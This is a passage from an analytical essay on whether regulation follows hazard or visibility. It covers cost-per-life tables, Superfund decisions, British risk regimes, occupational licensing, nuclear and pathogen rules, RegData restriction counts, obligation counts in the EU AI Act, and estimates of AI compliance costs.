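The estimate of 60,200 lives is much weaker. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that the EPA had implemented only 11. Tengs said that the calculation assumed zero implementation for just 20 of the 185, so it must have treated at least 59 measures that no agency ever required as if somebody were already paying for them. Tengs suggested that firms might have adopted some of them voluntarily, but Heinzerling finds this hard to believe of controls that supposedly cost millions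 of dollars for each year of life saved. If nobody adopted these measures, there was no spending on them that could be moved to vaccines.

The larger collection of 587 has similar problems among its costliest measures. No agency ever proposed the most expensive one, a limit on chloroform from 48 pulp mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Some measures appear twice with different cost estimates. Arsenic controls at glass plants, for instance, cost $2.3 million per year of life saved in one entry and $51 million in another.

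Counting years of life and then discounting them also works against rules on toxic substances. Suppose two rules cost $1 million each. One saves a 35-year-old from a fatal accident today, giving them 42 more years. The other prevents a cancer that would have killed somebody 30 years from now at the age of 70, giving them seven more years. At the 5% rate that Tengs and Graham used, the first rule costs about $57,000 per year of life and the second about $750,000, or 13 times as much, although each saves one person. The medians for toxic substances and injuries differed nearly 60-fold, so in a case like this the method explains much of the gap but not all of it.

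Critics also object that the tables count only deaths, which leaves out the nerve damage, infertility and harm to wildlife that toxic chemicals cause. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, add that people reasonably want more protection from some risks than from others of the same size. A day of skiing, a day of construction work and 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old legal limit all carry about the same chance of death, somewhat under one in a million, but the skier chose the risk, unlike the water drinker. Parker, in *Grading the Government*, criticises a whole family of such "scorecards", arguing that they mainly prove that strictly numerical cost-benefit analysis confuses people about complicated matters.

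I would not go that far, and neither do the numbers require it.

The gap between safety and cancer rules shrinks with every correction but remains. The tables are good evidence that American rules did not meet the standard of equal cost per unit of harm avoided, but they only weakly support the claim that reallocating budgets could save 60,000 people.

### Hazardous waste and the EPA's own ranking

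Congress created Superfund in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste sites. Because the EPA assesses the danger at each site separately, researchers can compare decisions within a single programme. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) did this for 150 sites in *How costly is "clean"?*. *Superfund Waste*, in The Wilson Quarterly, gives their totals as $2.2 billion in costs and 731 expected cancer cases, or about $3 million per case. At most of the sites, however, the cleanup would prevent less than a tenth of one case, at a cost of over $100 million per case.

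Porter's review of the pair's book *Calculating Risks?* highlights their finding that 95% of the spending removes only 0.5% of the cancer risk. If that split holds for the totals above, the first $110 million would prevent about 727 cancers at $150,000 each, and the other $2.1 billion would prevent fewer than four at more than $500 million each.

Part of the reason is that the EPA assumed people might one day live on the land. People lived on only 14 of the 150 sites. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, examined decisions at 130 sites and found that officials did not distinguish between risks to current residents and risks to hypothetical future ones. Political variables and biases in risk perception largely explained how much cancer risk officials allowed to remain after a cleanup. Politics also affected the cost per cancer prevented, especially at the least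 efficient cleanups.

Other researchers found that the EPA behaved more sensibly. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper analysed more than 100 sites and found that the agency preferred permanent solutions, such as burning contaminated soil instead of burying it under a cap, but only up to a certain extra cost, which was about $40 million at larger sites. They found little evidence that the wealth or make-up of the surrounding community affected this trade-off. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* describes a study of 110 sites which concluded that the agency weighed costs and benefits as far as the law allowed.

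The findings are compatible, because an agency can be careful about the price of a remedy after politics and law have set how clean the site must be. In 1986 Congress had told the EPA to pursue permanent remedies and strict standards. *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out a weakness in the cost figures, which compare the whole cost of a cleanup with only the cancers it prevents. At old mining sites, which are among the most expensive, the main danger is often nerve damage from lead.

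For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 senior managers and experts at the EPA ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk of cancer, other illness, ecological damage and other harm, such as property damage. They put indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and the thinning of the ozone layer near the top. They rated hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks as medium or low risks, though the agency spent heavily on them. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's ranking.

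This is some of the most direct evidence for visibility in any older sector, since the same organisation supplied both the budget and the ranking. But data on many of the problems were thin, so the staff relied heavily on judgement, and they ignored how much each problem would cost to fix. Congress also decided much of the budget and had given the agency little power over radon in homes. The staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so some problems may have ranked low because the EPA was already spending money on them.

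### Nine British regimes

In *The government of risk*, Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin (2001) compared the rules for nine risks in Britain: dangerous dogs, radon at home and at work, benzene in outdoor air and at work, pesticides in food and in drinking water, convicted paedophiles who might reoffend, and traffic on local roads. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, they looked at how officials gather information, set standards and change people's behaviour. They described each regime's size (how much regulation there is), structure (who does the work and with what resources) and style (the attitudes and working habits of the people who run it).

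They then considered three explanations for the differences. The first is market failure, which holds that the state steps in only where people can't easily learn about a risk or avoid it, and does the minimum needed. On this view, the state should do little about radon, because a homeowner can buy a test, and more about pit bulls, because a pedestrian can't opt out of meeting one. The second explanation is that rules follow public and media opinion, and the third is that they follow organised interests.

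*Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999), an earlier study of four of these risks, found that only the rules on dogs fitted the market-failure account, and even those not completely. For the other risks, the state did more than the account predicts in some respects and less in others. Public opinion and organised interests both seemed to matter, and sometimes had opposite effects.

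It is odd that dogs fitted best, because Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after newspapers covered a series of attacks. British commentators still use the Act as the standard example of a panicky law. A scandal can evidently push the state to act where it had good reason to, so the timing of a law is weak evidence about whether the law is justified.

Radon is the most useful case for separating the explanations, because the gas is equally dangerous in an office and a bedroom. British law requires employers to reduce high levels, whereas homeowners mostly get advice. Gray, Read and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2009 that radon in homes causes about 1,100 lung cancer deaths a year in the United Kingdom, mostly among smokers. Dogs, by comparison, kill a handful of people in a typical year. Market failure can explain why the rules differ between home and work, since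 employees don't control the ventilation. Enforceability can also explain it, because inspectors can enter an office but not a bedroom.

Nine cases from one country can't show which explanation is best, particularly when researchers have to judge how well each one fits. But they make it hard to believe that any single explanation will cover all risks. Hood and his co-authors found no uniform approach even within Britain.

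### Hairdressers and ambulance crews

Occupational licensing is simpler to compare because the burden is easy to express in days of training. *License to Work* (third edition, 2022) surveys 102 lower-income occupations. Its publisher, the Institute for Justice, is a libertarian law firm that sues American states over their licensing laws. On average, states require close to a year of training for cosmetologists and about five weeks for emergency medical technicians (EMTs). Most of the other occupations in the survey also face heavier requirements than EMTs.

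An EMT's mistake can kill somebody within minutes, while a cosmetologist's is more likely to burn a scalp or spread an infection. If training followed hazard, EMTs would have to train for longer than cosmetologists. Interest-group politics is a plausible explanation for why they don't. Cosmetology schools earn money from long courses, and licensed practitioners, who often sit on the boards that set the rules, gain from having fewer competitors. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina board, controlled by working dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth.

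Defenders of licensing have reasonable objections to the comparison. EMT is the entry-level grade, and paramedics, who perform riskier procedures, usually train for more than 1,000 hours. EMTs also work under a doctor's direction and follow written protocols, so their licence is only one of several controls, whereas a cosmetologist may work alone with bleach and other strong chemicals. The publisher picks examples that help its lawsuits, and comparing hairdressers with electricians would make the rules look much more reasonable.

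The differences between states are harder to defend. States have set the minimum training for cosmetologists at anywhere from 1,000 to 2,100 hours. Hazard does not explain that range, because hair dye is no more dangerous in one state than in another.

### Coal, nuclear power and the harm that rules prevent

The comparisons so far have measured rules against deaths or expected deaths, which can be badly misleading for activities that could cause a catastrophe. Nuclear power is the usual example. In an Our World in Data comparison, Hannah Ritchie estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 0.03 from nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, which makes coal roughly 800 times as deadly. Yet a nuclear plant needs far more licensing, inspection and paperwork than a coal plant, which looks like an even worse mismatch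 than the one between hairdressers and EMTs.

As with the imaginary chlorine plant, the low death rate for nuclear power is partly a result of its rules. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of the reactor core melted, but a strong containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material. The average radiation dose to people nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had no such building. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a United Nations group estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people could eventually die of radiation-induced cancer. The reactors also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of containment. But a death rate averaged over well-protected reactors understates the harm an unprotected one could do.

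Coal shows the same effect over time. Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that fine particles from American coal plants killed about 43,000 people a year between 1999 and 2007, and about 1,600 in 2020. By then, plants had installed equipment to remove sulphur, partly because of federal rules, and many had closed.

None of this proves that every nuclear rule is worthwhile. The containment building may prevent nearly all the harm while some of the required documentation prevents none, and we can't tell which rules matter from the total number of deaths. The cost of nuclear plants is also an imperfect measure of regulatory burden. A 2020 study in *Joule* by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. It found that safety rules explained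 only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings.

Near misses give better information about hazard than deaths do. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the pressurised water. Nobody was hurt, so the episode adds nothing to deaths per terawatt-hour, but it shows how close a regulated plant can come to a serious accident. The American nuclear regulator estimates how likely each event like this was to end in a damaged core. Reports of AI incidents could support similar estimates, provided that companies also report incidents that caused no harm.

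### Research on dangerous pathogens

Research on dangerous pathogens has caused little visible harm but has a very large worst case, which makes it one of the closest parallels to frontier AI. The main American rules cover about 60 "select agents", including those that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. Any public or private laboratory that holds one must register with the government, accept inspections and send staff for FBI background checks, and violations can be crimes.

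The list follows hazard, but incidents prompted the rules. In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier, and the next year Congress required controls on transfers. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession. Legislators had learned how easily someone could obtain plague and anthrax, though neither had become deadlier.

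Outside the list, the rules depend heavily on who pays for the work. Institutions that accept grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must follow its safety guidelines on genetic engineering. A federal policy issued in May 2024 added stricter review for federally funded experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. A company that made the same modification to an unlisted virus with its own money would not have needed that review.

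A 2022 experiment at Boston University showed that oversight can depend on who funds research rather than on how dangerous it is. Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the virus that causes Covid-19. The hybrid killed eight of ten infected mice, a smaller share than the original strain killed. NIH officials asked why nobody had told them about the experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself, and that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved it.

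On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace it within 120 days. He also paused federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and asked for a strategy, within 180 days, for governing research that receives no federal money. The first deadline passed in September without a replacement. Officials with no power over a laboratory's funding could still rely on the select agent list and any local rules that applied.

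Private work can also escape notice entirely. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, who had come about a building code violation, saw a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical tests. It held around 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious agents, including HIV and the malaria parasite. Federal inspectors found no select agents.

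## Counting obligations in legal texts

Calculating the cost per death prevented takes a long record of accidents, which AI does not have. But a program can count the binding words in a rule as soon as a government publishes it. Economists use this measure, called a restriction count, to compare regulation across industries and decades. For AI law, the count depends heavily on how the drafters arranged their sentences.

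### How RegData works

Economists used to measure American regulation mainly by its length in pages. *RegData* (Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin, 2014) explains the problems with this measure. The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, prints new rules alongside meeting notices, economic analyses and occasionally hundreds of blank pages. An agency also has to publish pages to repeal a rule, so deregulation can look like more regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations is a better source because it contains the rules themselves and can get shorter.

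RegData, the database that Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin built from the code, began at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia. Its program searches for "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited", which they chose because these terms usually mark an obligation or a prohibition. Each occurrence counts as one restriction, whether it concerns a reactor's cooling system or the layout of a form. The whole code contained 1,315,435 restrictions in 2022, as McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues report in *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide* (2023).

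The program counts the restrictions in each "part" of the code. A part averages about 7,500 words and usually covers a single programme, such as the licensing of nuclear reactors. Titles, the largest divisions, cover too many subjects, and paragraphs average only 39 words, too few to show which industry they concern.

The code is not arranged by industry. A shipowner, for example, may have to check the titles on shipping, navigation and transportation. RegData therefore uses a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a part is relevant to each industry in the standard North American classification. The classifier learns from documents whose industries are already known, mostly federal rules that name the businesses they affect. Multiplying and adding gives the count for an industry:

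industry restrictions = sum over all parts of (restrictions in the part × relevance to the industry)

If one part has 400 restrictions and a relevance of 0.9 to chemical makers, and another has 1,000 restrictions and a relevance of 0.1, the two add 360 + 100 = 460 restrictions to the chemical industry's total.

The restriction count is easy to reproduce, but the relevance figure is much less certain. When McLaughlin and colleagues tested their 2023 classifier on documents it had not seen, about a third of the industry labels it assigned were wrong on average, and it missed half of the correct ones. The problem is worse for AI because the industry classification has no category for it. At the classifier's level of detail, a frontier developer would probably count as a publisher, along with newspapers and other software companies, or as a provider of scientific services. The team found 5,085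 training documents for chemical manufacturing but only 211 for publishing.

### Why the versions do not mix

The five strings have stayed the same since the first release in 2012, but almost everything else has changed. The earliest versions matched parts to industries by searching for keywords, and version 2.1 switched to machine learning, according to *The History of RegData* by QuantGov, the project that maintains the data.

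Version 4.0, released in May 2021, added a second way of counting restrictions. The original method counts a sentence saying that a company "shall" do the following ten things as one restriction. The new method, which QuantGov calls "restrictions 2.0", also counts obligations in lists and bullet points. The database includes both counts, and its makers expect most researchers to prefer the new one.

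Version 5.0, from July 2023, replaced a classifier that used the words in a document but ignored their order. The new classifier uses RoBERTa, a language model, to pick one of 24 broad sectors and then choose among the industries within it. It averaged 56% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, against about 14% for the weakest methods the team tried. The team also stopped classifying at the finest level of detail because it had too few training documents to distinguish, for example, soybean farms from dry pea farms.

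McLaughlin and colleagues warn researchers not to combine industry figures from different versions. Suppose the old classifier gave a part with 1,000 restrictions a relevance of 0.2 to publishing, and the new one gives it 0.6. The part's contribution to the industry's total rises from 200 to 600 although the law has not changed. A researcher who joined the two series would see a sudden increase in regulation in the year where they were joined.

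Binding density, a newer measure built on version 6.0, is the expected number of restrictions per 1,000 words, weighted by relevance to each industry. It covers 1970 to 2025. It rises clearly and stays higher for the industries that major new laws target, which suggests that it picks up real changes. Between 1998 and 2024, one more restriction per 1,000 words was associated with about 0.7% less real output in an industry and about 1.2% less value added.

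Density corrects for the length of a text, but adding two pages of definitions to a law lowers its density without easing any duty. The association with output is also weaker evidence of cost than it looks, since other things may have changed in an industry at the same time. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2020) found in *More Laws, More Growth?* that more detailed legislation in US states tended to increase growth, perhaps because it settles questions that businesses would otherwise have to guess at.

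Some economists instead track regulation through news coverage, which gives most weight to the changes that journalists find important. This would be a poor way to test whether rules follow hazard or visibility, because the measure of regulation would itself depend on visibility.

### Ranking federal agencies

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has used RegData to look for models for an AI regulator. Its *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scores US federal agencies on five variables to find good subjects for case studies. It measures intensity by restriction count and expertise by the share of staff with doctorates. For risk assessment and uncertainty, it searches the code for terms such as "risk analysis" and "Monte Carlo", a simulation method. The fifth variable is fines on large companies. Each agency then gets a percentile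 rank among the agencies with data.

| Agency | Intensity | Expertise | Fines | Risk assessment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 99 | 89 | 82 | 75 | 0 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 98 | no data | 90 | 95 | 0 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 | 98 |
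| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 96 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Federal Aviation Administration's space office | 75 | no data | no data | 98 | 99 |

The communications regulator ranks above the nuclear regulator on intensity. The FDA approves vaccines and heart valves, but its highest-scoring rule across the text-based variables is on food labelling. Anyone who used intensity to measure strictness would conclude that American rules hardly follow hazard.

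Agency size explains much of this, because an agency's score is the total for all its rules, which grows with the number of subjects it covers. The FCC regulates radio, television, telephone, cable and satellite companies, and most businesses face only a fraction of its rules. The NRC regulates one industry, and a company that runs a reactor has to follow a large part of its rules. The FCC's total is about twice the NRC's (1,184,725 against 597,188), but the totals don't show which agency imposes more on a typical company.

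The ranking of individual rules has similar problems.

| Part of the federal code | Restrictions |
|---|---|
| Emission standards for hazardous air pollutants | 869,370 |
| General workplace safety and health standards | 750,898 |
| Lifesaving equipment on ships | 203,556 |
| Radio broadcast services | 128,506 |
| Households' eligibility for food assistance | 97,795 |
| Licensing of nuclear facilities | 86,969 |
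| Safety of commercial space launches | 55,110 |

A single part contains emission limits for dozens of kinds of factory, but most factories need only the few sections about their own processes. The figures also presumably add together many annual editions of the code, since the EPA's total of 4.8 million restrictions is more than three times the number in the whole code in 2022. This would inflate the counts for older rules relative to newer ones. The part on space launches is much newer than the part on radio, so fewer editions of it would be counted. Adding editions together would also explain why a part on penicillin that is now empty has one of the FDA's highest counts.

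The fines measure has a different bias. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took each agency's 1,000 largest fines since 2000 and kept those against companies now in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They combined the total value, the number of fines above $30 million and the number above 0.1% of the company's market value. The SEC's fines totalled $22 billion, with 118 above $30 million, while the NRC's totalled $55 million, with one above $30 million. Financial offences often involve huge sums, so the fines for them are large too. Agencies that deal with physical danger can often stop the activity instead. The FDA, for example, generally makes companies suspend sales of dangerous products rather than fining them.

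To check their results, Anderson-Samways and colleagues interviewed five experts on American regulation. The experts' choices matched the intensity scores fairly well, and the three highest-scoring agencies they named were the EPA, the FDA and the aviation regulator. The match was poor on enforcement. Three of the five experts praised the Department of Transportation, which scored in the 36th percentile on fines, and one named the Department of Agriculture, which scored in the 4th. Two experts thought the FDA dealt well with uncertainty, but it scored 0 on that variable because none of the search terms appeared in its rules. The NRC scored 98 on the same variable, based on only 14 mentions.

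Anderson-Samways and colleagues also tried to measure attention to tail risks, which are unlikely but disastrous events. This is the variable that matters most for AI. They drew up 20 main terms, including "black swan" and "catastrophic risk", and asked two experts which ones captured the idea. The experts agreed on fewer than half of the terms, no better than chance, and the team discarded the results. In the interviews, two of the five experts said that no federal agency explicitly tries to guard against such risks.

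A researcher who cannot tell from the text whether a rule aims at catastrophes can use a word count to find how many obligations exist, but not which hazards they address. This is a serious gap for anyone testing whether rules follow catastrophic potential. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend their scores only for choosing case studies, and acknowledge that a rule on train horns at level crossings scored among the most relevant to AI.

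### Counting the EU AI Act

Nobody appears to have published a count of the restrictions in AI statutes. QuantGov has data for the United States, its states, Canada, Australia, Britain and India, but not for the European Union. The state statutes in its bulk files date from August 2021, before any state had passed a law on frontier models. The restrictions in a few provisions are easy to count by hand. Two articles of the EU's AI Act are useful to compare because one deals with a visible and mostly mild harm and the other with the most capable models.

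Article 50, on transparency, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, mark AI-generated content and disclose deepfakes. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Its first paragraph says their developers "shall" do four things: evaluate and test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The table gives the count for the text the EU adopted in 2024. None of the other four strings appears in either article.

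| Provision | Plain count | Count including lists | Duties that fall on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1), on chatbots | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All of Article 50 | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| Article 55(1), on the most capable models | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All of Article 55 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

By the plain count of "shall", the Act has twice as many obligations for chatbot disclosure as for the most capable models, and Article 50 as a whole scores almost six times as high as Article 55. These ratios are weaker evidence that obligations follow visibility than they appear, because the count depends on how the duties are drafted. The four duties in Article 55(1) share a single "shall" because they are in a lettered list, and writing them as four sentences would have raised that paragraph's count from one to four without changing the law.

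Counting list items reverses the ranking of the two opening paragraphs, both by number of restrictions and by density. Article 50(1) has two restrictions in about 110 words, or 18 per 1,000 words. Article 55(1) has about 140 words, so its density is 7 per 1,000 by the plain count and 28 with the list. List items are themselves a rough unit, since the one on incidents requires developers to track, document and report them. Counting each main verb in Article 55(1) separately would give seven duties.

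A word count can also include exemptions as if they were obligations. The second "shall" in Article 50(1) is in a sentence saying that the duty "shall not apply" to certain systems that the police use. Of the 17 uses of "shall" in Article 50, five introduce exemptions of this kind, two preserve other laws, and one requires the EU's AI Office to encourage codes of practice. The other nine impose duties on companies, or on others who use AI systems, but the duties fall on several groups, including makers of chatbots, users of emotion-recognition software and publishers of deepfakes. Few of these face all nine. A developer of one of the most capable models, by contrast, must meet every duty in Article 55(1) as well as the documentation and copyright duties that Article 53 places on makers of general-purpose models.

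Chatbots have more obligations under the AI Act by a plain count, but the text does not show that those obligations are heavier. It better supports a modest version of the visibility account. European legislators devoted a whole article to harms the public can see, with duties spread over many users and companies, but they did not neglect the less visible hazard.

A plain count understates the Act's outright bans most. Article 5, as adopted, introduces them with the phrase "shall be prohibited", which contains two of the five strings, and then lists eight practices, such as social scoring. A company that sold a social scoring system would have to stop altogether, but a plain count would give that ban the same weight as the chatbot rule and its police exemption.

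### Comparing the AI Act with American orders

The same word can also impose obligations on different people in different texts. Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, used language-processing software to compare the AI Act with four executive orders that President Trump issued in January and July 2025. The orders concern American leadership in AI, "woke" AI in the federal government, exports of American AI technology and permits for data centres.

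Nizza weighted words with a standard formula that multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a factor that is larger when fewer other texts contain the word. "Shall" had a weight of 0.71 in Trump's orders and 0.36 in the AI Act. This weight is a poor measure of strictness, since using it that way would make Trump's orders seem much stricter than the AI Act.

Nizza explains that the orders mostly use "shall" to direct federal agencies and contain few terms that would suggest binding obligations on companies. The AI Act relies less on the word because it places many of its demands in technical requirements and definitions. The weight of "shall" also depends on the other words in each text. The Act repeats "system", "provider" and "high-risk" so often that "shall" makes up a smaller share of the total.

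Other parts of Nizza's comparison fit this reading. The most prominent words in the AI Act include "high-risk", "conformity" and "compliance", while those in the orders include "national", "promote" and "support". This is good evidence that the texts serve different purposes, but weaker evidence about how strictly the EU and the United States regulate AI, because the American sample leaves out state laws such as California's SB 53, which do bind companies.

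Nizza also asked four chatbots to comment on the texts and scored the tone of their answers. Answers from Mistral, made by a French company, were more positive about the AI Act than about the orders, while those from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini tended to favour the orders. Nizza rightly warns that four models are too few to establish a national bias. The tone scores also don't measure how much each text requires.

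Translation also makes comparisons between countries harder. Chinese regulations express most duties with the word *yingdang*, which translators render as "shall", "should" or "must". "Should" is not one of the five strings, so a translator who habitually uses it could remove most of a Chinese rule's obligations from the count.

### What a word count misses

Even a correct count of obligations would be a poor guide to the burden they impose. McLaughlin (2026), in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, gives two examples from recent American deregulation. One agency deleted an entire part of the code that contained only a cross-reference to rules elsewhere. Another stopped requiring certain foreign religious workers who had reached their maximum stay to spend a year abroad before returning. The second change would barely change a word count, but it would matter a great deal to the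 workers and their congregations.

McLaughlin, who helped to create RegData, now argues that no single measure is enough. The official tally for the first eight months of fiscal year 2025 listed 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, with claimed savings of $211.8 billion. Only 218 of the 646 changed the code, where restrictions fell by 9,751, or 0.87%. McLaughlin and a colleague are therefore reading each final rule to see what it does. So far they have identified 481 deregulatory actions among 2,334 final rules, only 13 of which came with dollar figures. To measure cost more directly, economists have looked at how much working time employees spend on compliance.

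Counting obligations also misses delays. Of the 481 actions, 128 only postponed a rule, which can save companies a lot of money without removing any text. After the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties, a count of the Act's high-risk requirements would be about as high as before, although companies do not yet have to meet them. Enforcement can also change while the text stays the same, as when Colorado's attorney general promised to concentrate on the worst violations.

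Counting obligations gives vague duties the same weight as precise ones. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their most capable models. Depending on what regulators consider adequate, that could mean a routine audit or years of work to keep out foreign intelligence services. Article 50 requires companies to inform people about AI no later than their first interaction with it, which a chatbot company can do with a line of text. Each duty contains one "shall", so each adds one to the count. If the most dangerous activities tend to have the vaguest rules, because legislators know least about how to make them safe, word counts will systematically understate how much the law requires where hazard is greatest.

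Some evidence suggests that counts are still informative. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Jones, who found that heavily regulated American facilities did more to prevent pollution than lightly regulated ones. Counts are probably most reliable for following one body of law over time, since a single agency tends to keep the same drafting habits. Even then, a count can fall because requirements have moved to another document. The code's total fell by 5,606 restrictions between 2021 and 2022, which surprised McLaughlin and colleagues because it had fallen only a handful of times in half a century. They traced the fall mainly to two EPA actions that had moved requirements out of the code and into separate documents, which the code now refers to and companies still had to follow. The two actions removed 9,678 restrictions from the count, while rules elsewhere added 4,072.

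Such references appear in about 6.4% of the parts of the code, and the EPA, the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation use them most. All three deal with physical hazards, for which engineers write detailed technical standards. A plain count may therefore leave out more of the rules for dangerous activities than of those for harmless ones.

AI law depends on outside documents even more. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until the EU has technical standards. The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, is about 40 pages long and contains ten commitments on matters such as risk assessment, security and incident reporting. It explains in detail what the four duties in Article 55(1) involve. A RegData-style count of the Act would miss all of it. Adding the code to the count would not help much, because the code mostly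 uses "commit to" and "will" for what signatories promise, and neither is on the list of five.

California's SB 53 goes further by leaving much of the content to the companies. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the company decides, for example, which test results would make it delay a release. Two developers bound by the same "shalls" can therefore have very different obligations, and a researcher would have to read both frameworks to find out which developer has promised more.

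## Estimating what compliance costs

To estimate a rule's cost before it takes effect, officials list the tasks it creates and price the time each will take. After rules take effect, economists can use payrolls to estimate how much companies pay staff to deal with them.

### Hours, wages and firms

The Standard Cost Model came from the Netherlands, and almost every EU government has since adopted a version of it. An annex published by the UK government gives the formula, which in plain words is:

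cost = (hourly wage × hours per task) × (number of firms × times a year)

If a form takes five hours at €40 an hour, each filing costs €200. If 2,000 firms file it four times a year, the 8,000 filings cost €1.6 million a year. Officials then subtract the cost of work that firms would do anyway. *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'*, a guide to the method, calls this work "business as usual" and counts only the rest as a burden of the law.

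The main estimate of what it costs to comply with the EU's AI Act comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission paid for. They priced five planned requirements for a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. For human oversight, they assumed ten hours of work on hiring, nine on software upgrades and eight on training. At €32 an hour, those 27 hours cost €864. They added €500 for software and €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time over a year, for a total of €7,764.

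The five requirements together take 343 hours, or €10,977. Outside services and extra staff raise the total to €29,277 a year, about 17% of the system's cost.

Renda and colleagues scaled their cost per system up to the whole EU by dividing a forecast of AI spending by €170,000 to estimate the number of systems. Their higher forecast for 2025, €66 billion, gives about 390,000 systems and a cost of €11.4 billion if the law covers them all. They then assumed that companies would already be doing 36% of the work by 2025 and that only a tenth of systems would count as high-risk. These assumptions cut the cost to €726 million, or €347 million on their lower forecast.

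This method can't show whether burden rises with hazard inside the high-risk tier. It sets compliance cost at the same percentage of development cost for every regulated system, so a program that sorts job applications gets the same estimate as an equally expensive one that helps to run a water supply. The €32 wage is also doubtful, since most of the specialists at a workshop on the estimates thought it too low for AI experts. Doubling it would raise the total to about €40,000, or 24% of the system's cost, excluding outside legal advice.

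### From 17% down to 4%

DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported the 17% from Renda and colleagues' study as a share of total AI investment costs. But that figure applies only to a regulated system whose developer does not already do any of the required work. After allowing for existing practice, Renda and colleagues put the cost at €18,629, or 11%.

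The Commission gave a lower estimate when it proposed the Act. It left out the €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because any company has to make its product work, and it counted human oversight as a cost to the customers who use the system. That left about €10,000. It then subtracted a third for work companies already do and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000, around 4% of the development cost.

An estimate can reasonably leave out accuracy costs for a careful developer, but a careless one would have to pay them, and its systems are the most likely to fail. An average for well-run companies therefore leaves out the cases in which the law would cost the most and probably do the most good.

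The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the Act, warned in 2021 that it would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to the same number if the law covers every AI system and no one already does any of the required work. Adjusting for the systems the law doesn't cover and the work already being done lowers the total to €2.4 billion.

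The think tank also warned that a small firm could pay up to €400,000. That is close to the study's highest figure for setting up a quality management system, a set of company-wide procedures, for €330,000 and maintaining it for a year for €71,400. Many companies that need such a system already have one. For the rest, the cost depends mostly on the firm's size. A firm that sells a single €170,000 AI system would pay more for the procedures than the product costs, while a firm with 20 AI systems would pay €16,500 per system to set them up. Neither figure depends on how dangerous the AI systems are.

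### What payrolls reveal

Simkovic and Zhang (2019), in *Measuring Regulation*, estimate compliance costs from the share of wages that companies spend on regulatory tasks. Their example is an industry with two workers. One earns $20 an hour and has no regulatory tasks. The other earns $40 an hour and has two tasks, one of them regulatory and a third as important as the other, so regulation counts as a quarter of the job. The industry therefore spends $10 of every $60 in wages on regulation, which gives it a Regulation Index of 17%.

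For real industries, the calculation is:

index = 100 × sum over jobs of (regulatory share × staff × wage) ÷ sum over jobs of (staff × wage)

The regulatory shares come from a US Department of Labor database that lists 19,612 tasks across 964 occupations. Simkovic and Zhang searched it for words such as "compliance", "legal", "safety" and "regulation", removed false matches by hand and kept 833 tasks. They counted only the 20 occupations in which such tasks make up more than a fifth of the work, including lawyers and compliance officers. The employment and wage data come from official surveys and cover more than 270 industries from 1990 to 2017.

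They then checked whether the index moved when the law did, comparing each affected industry with others that buy its products.

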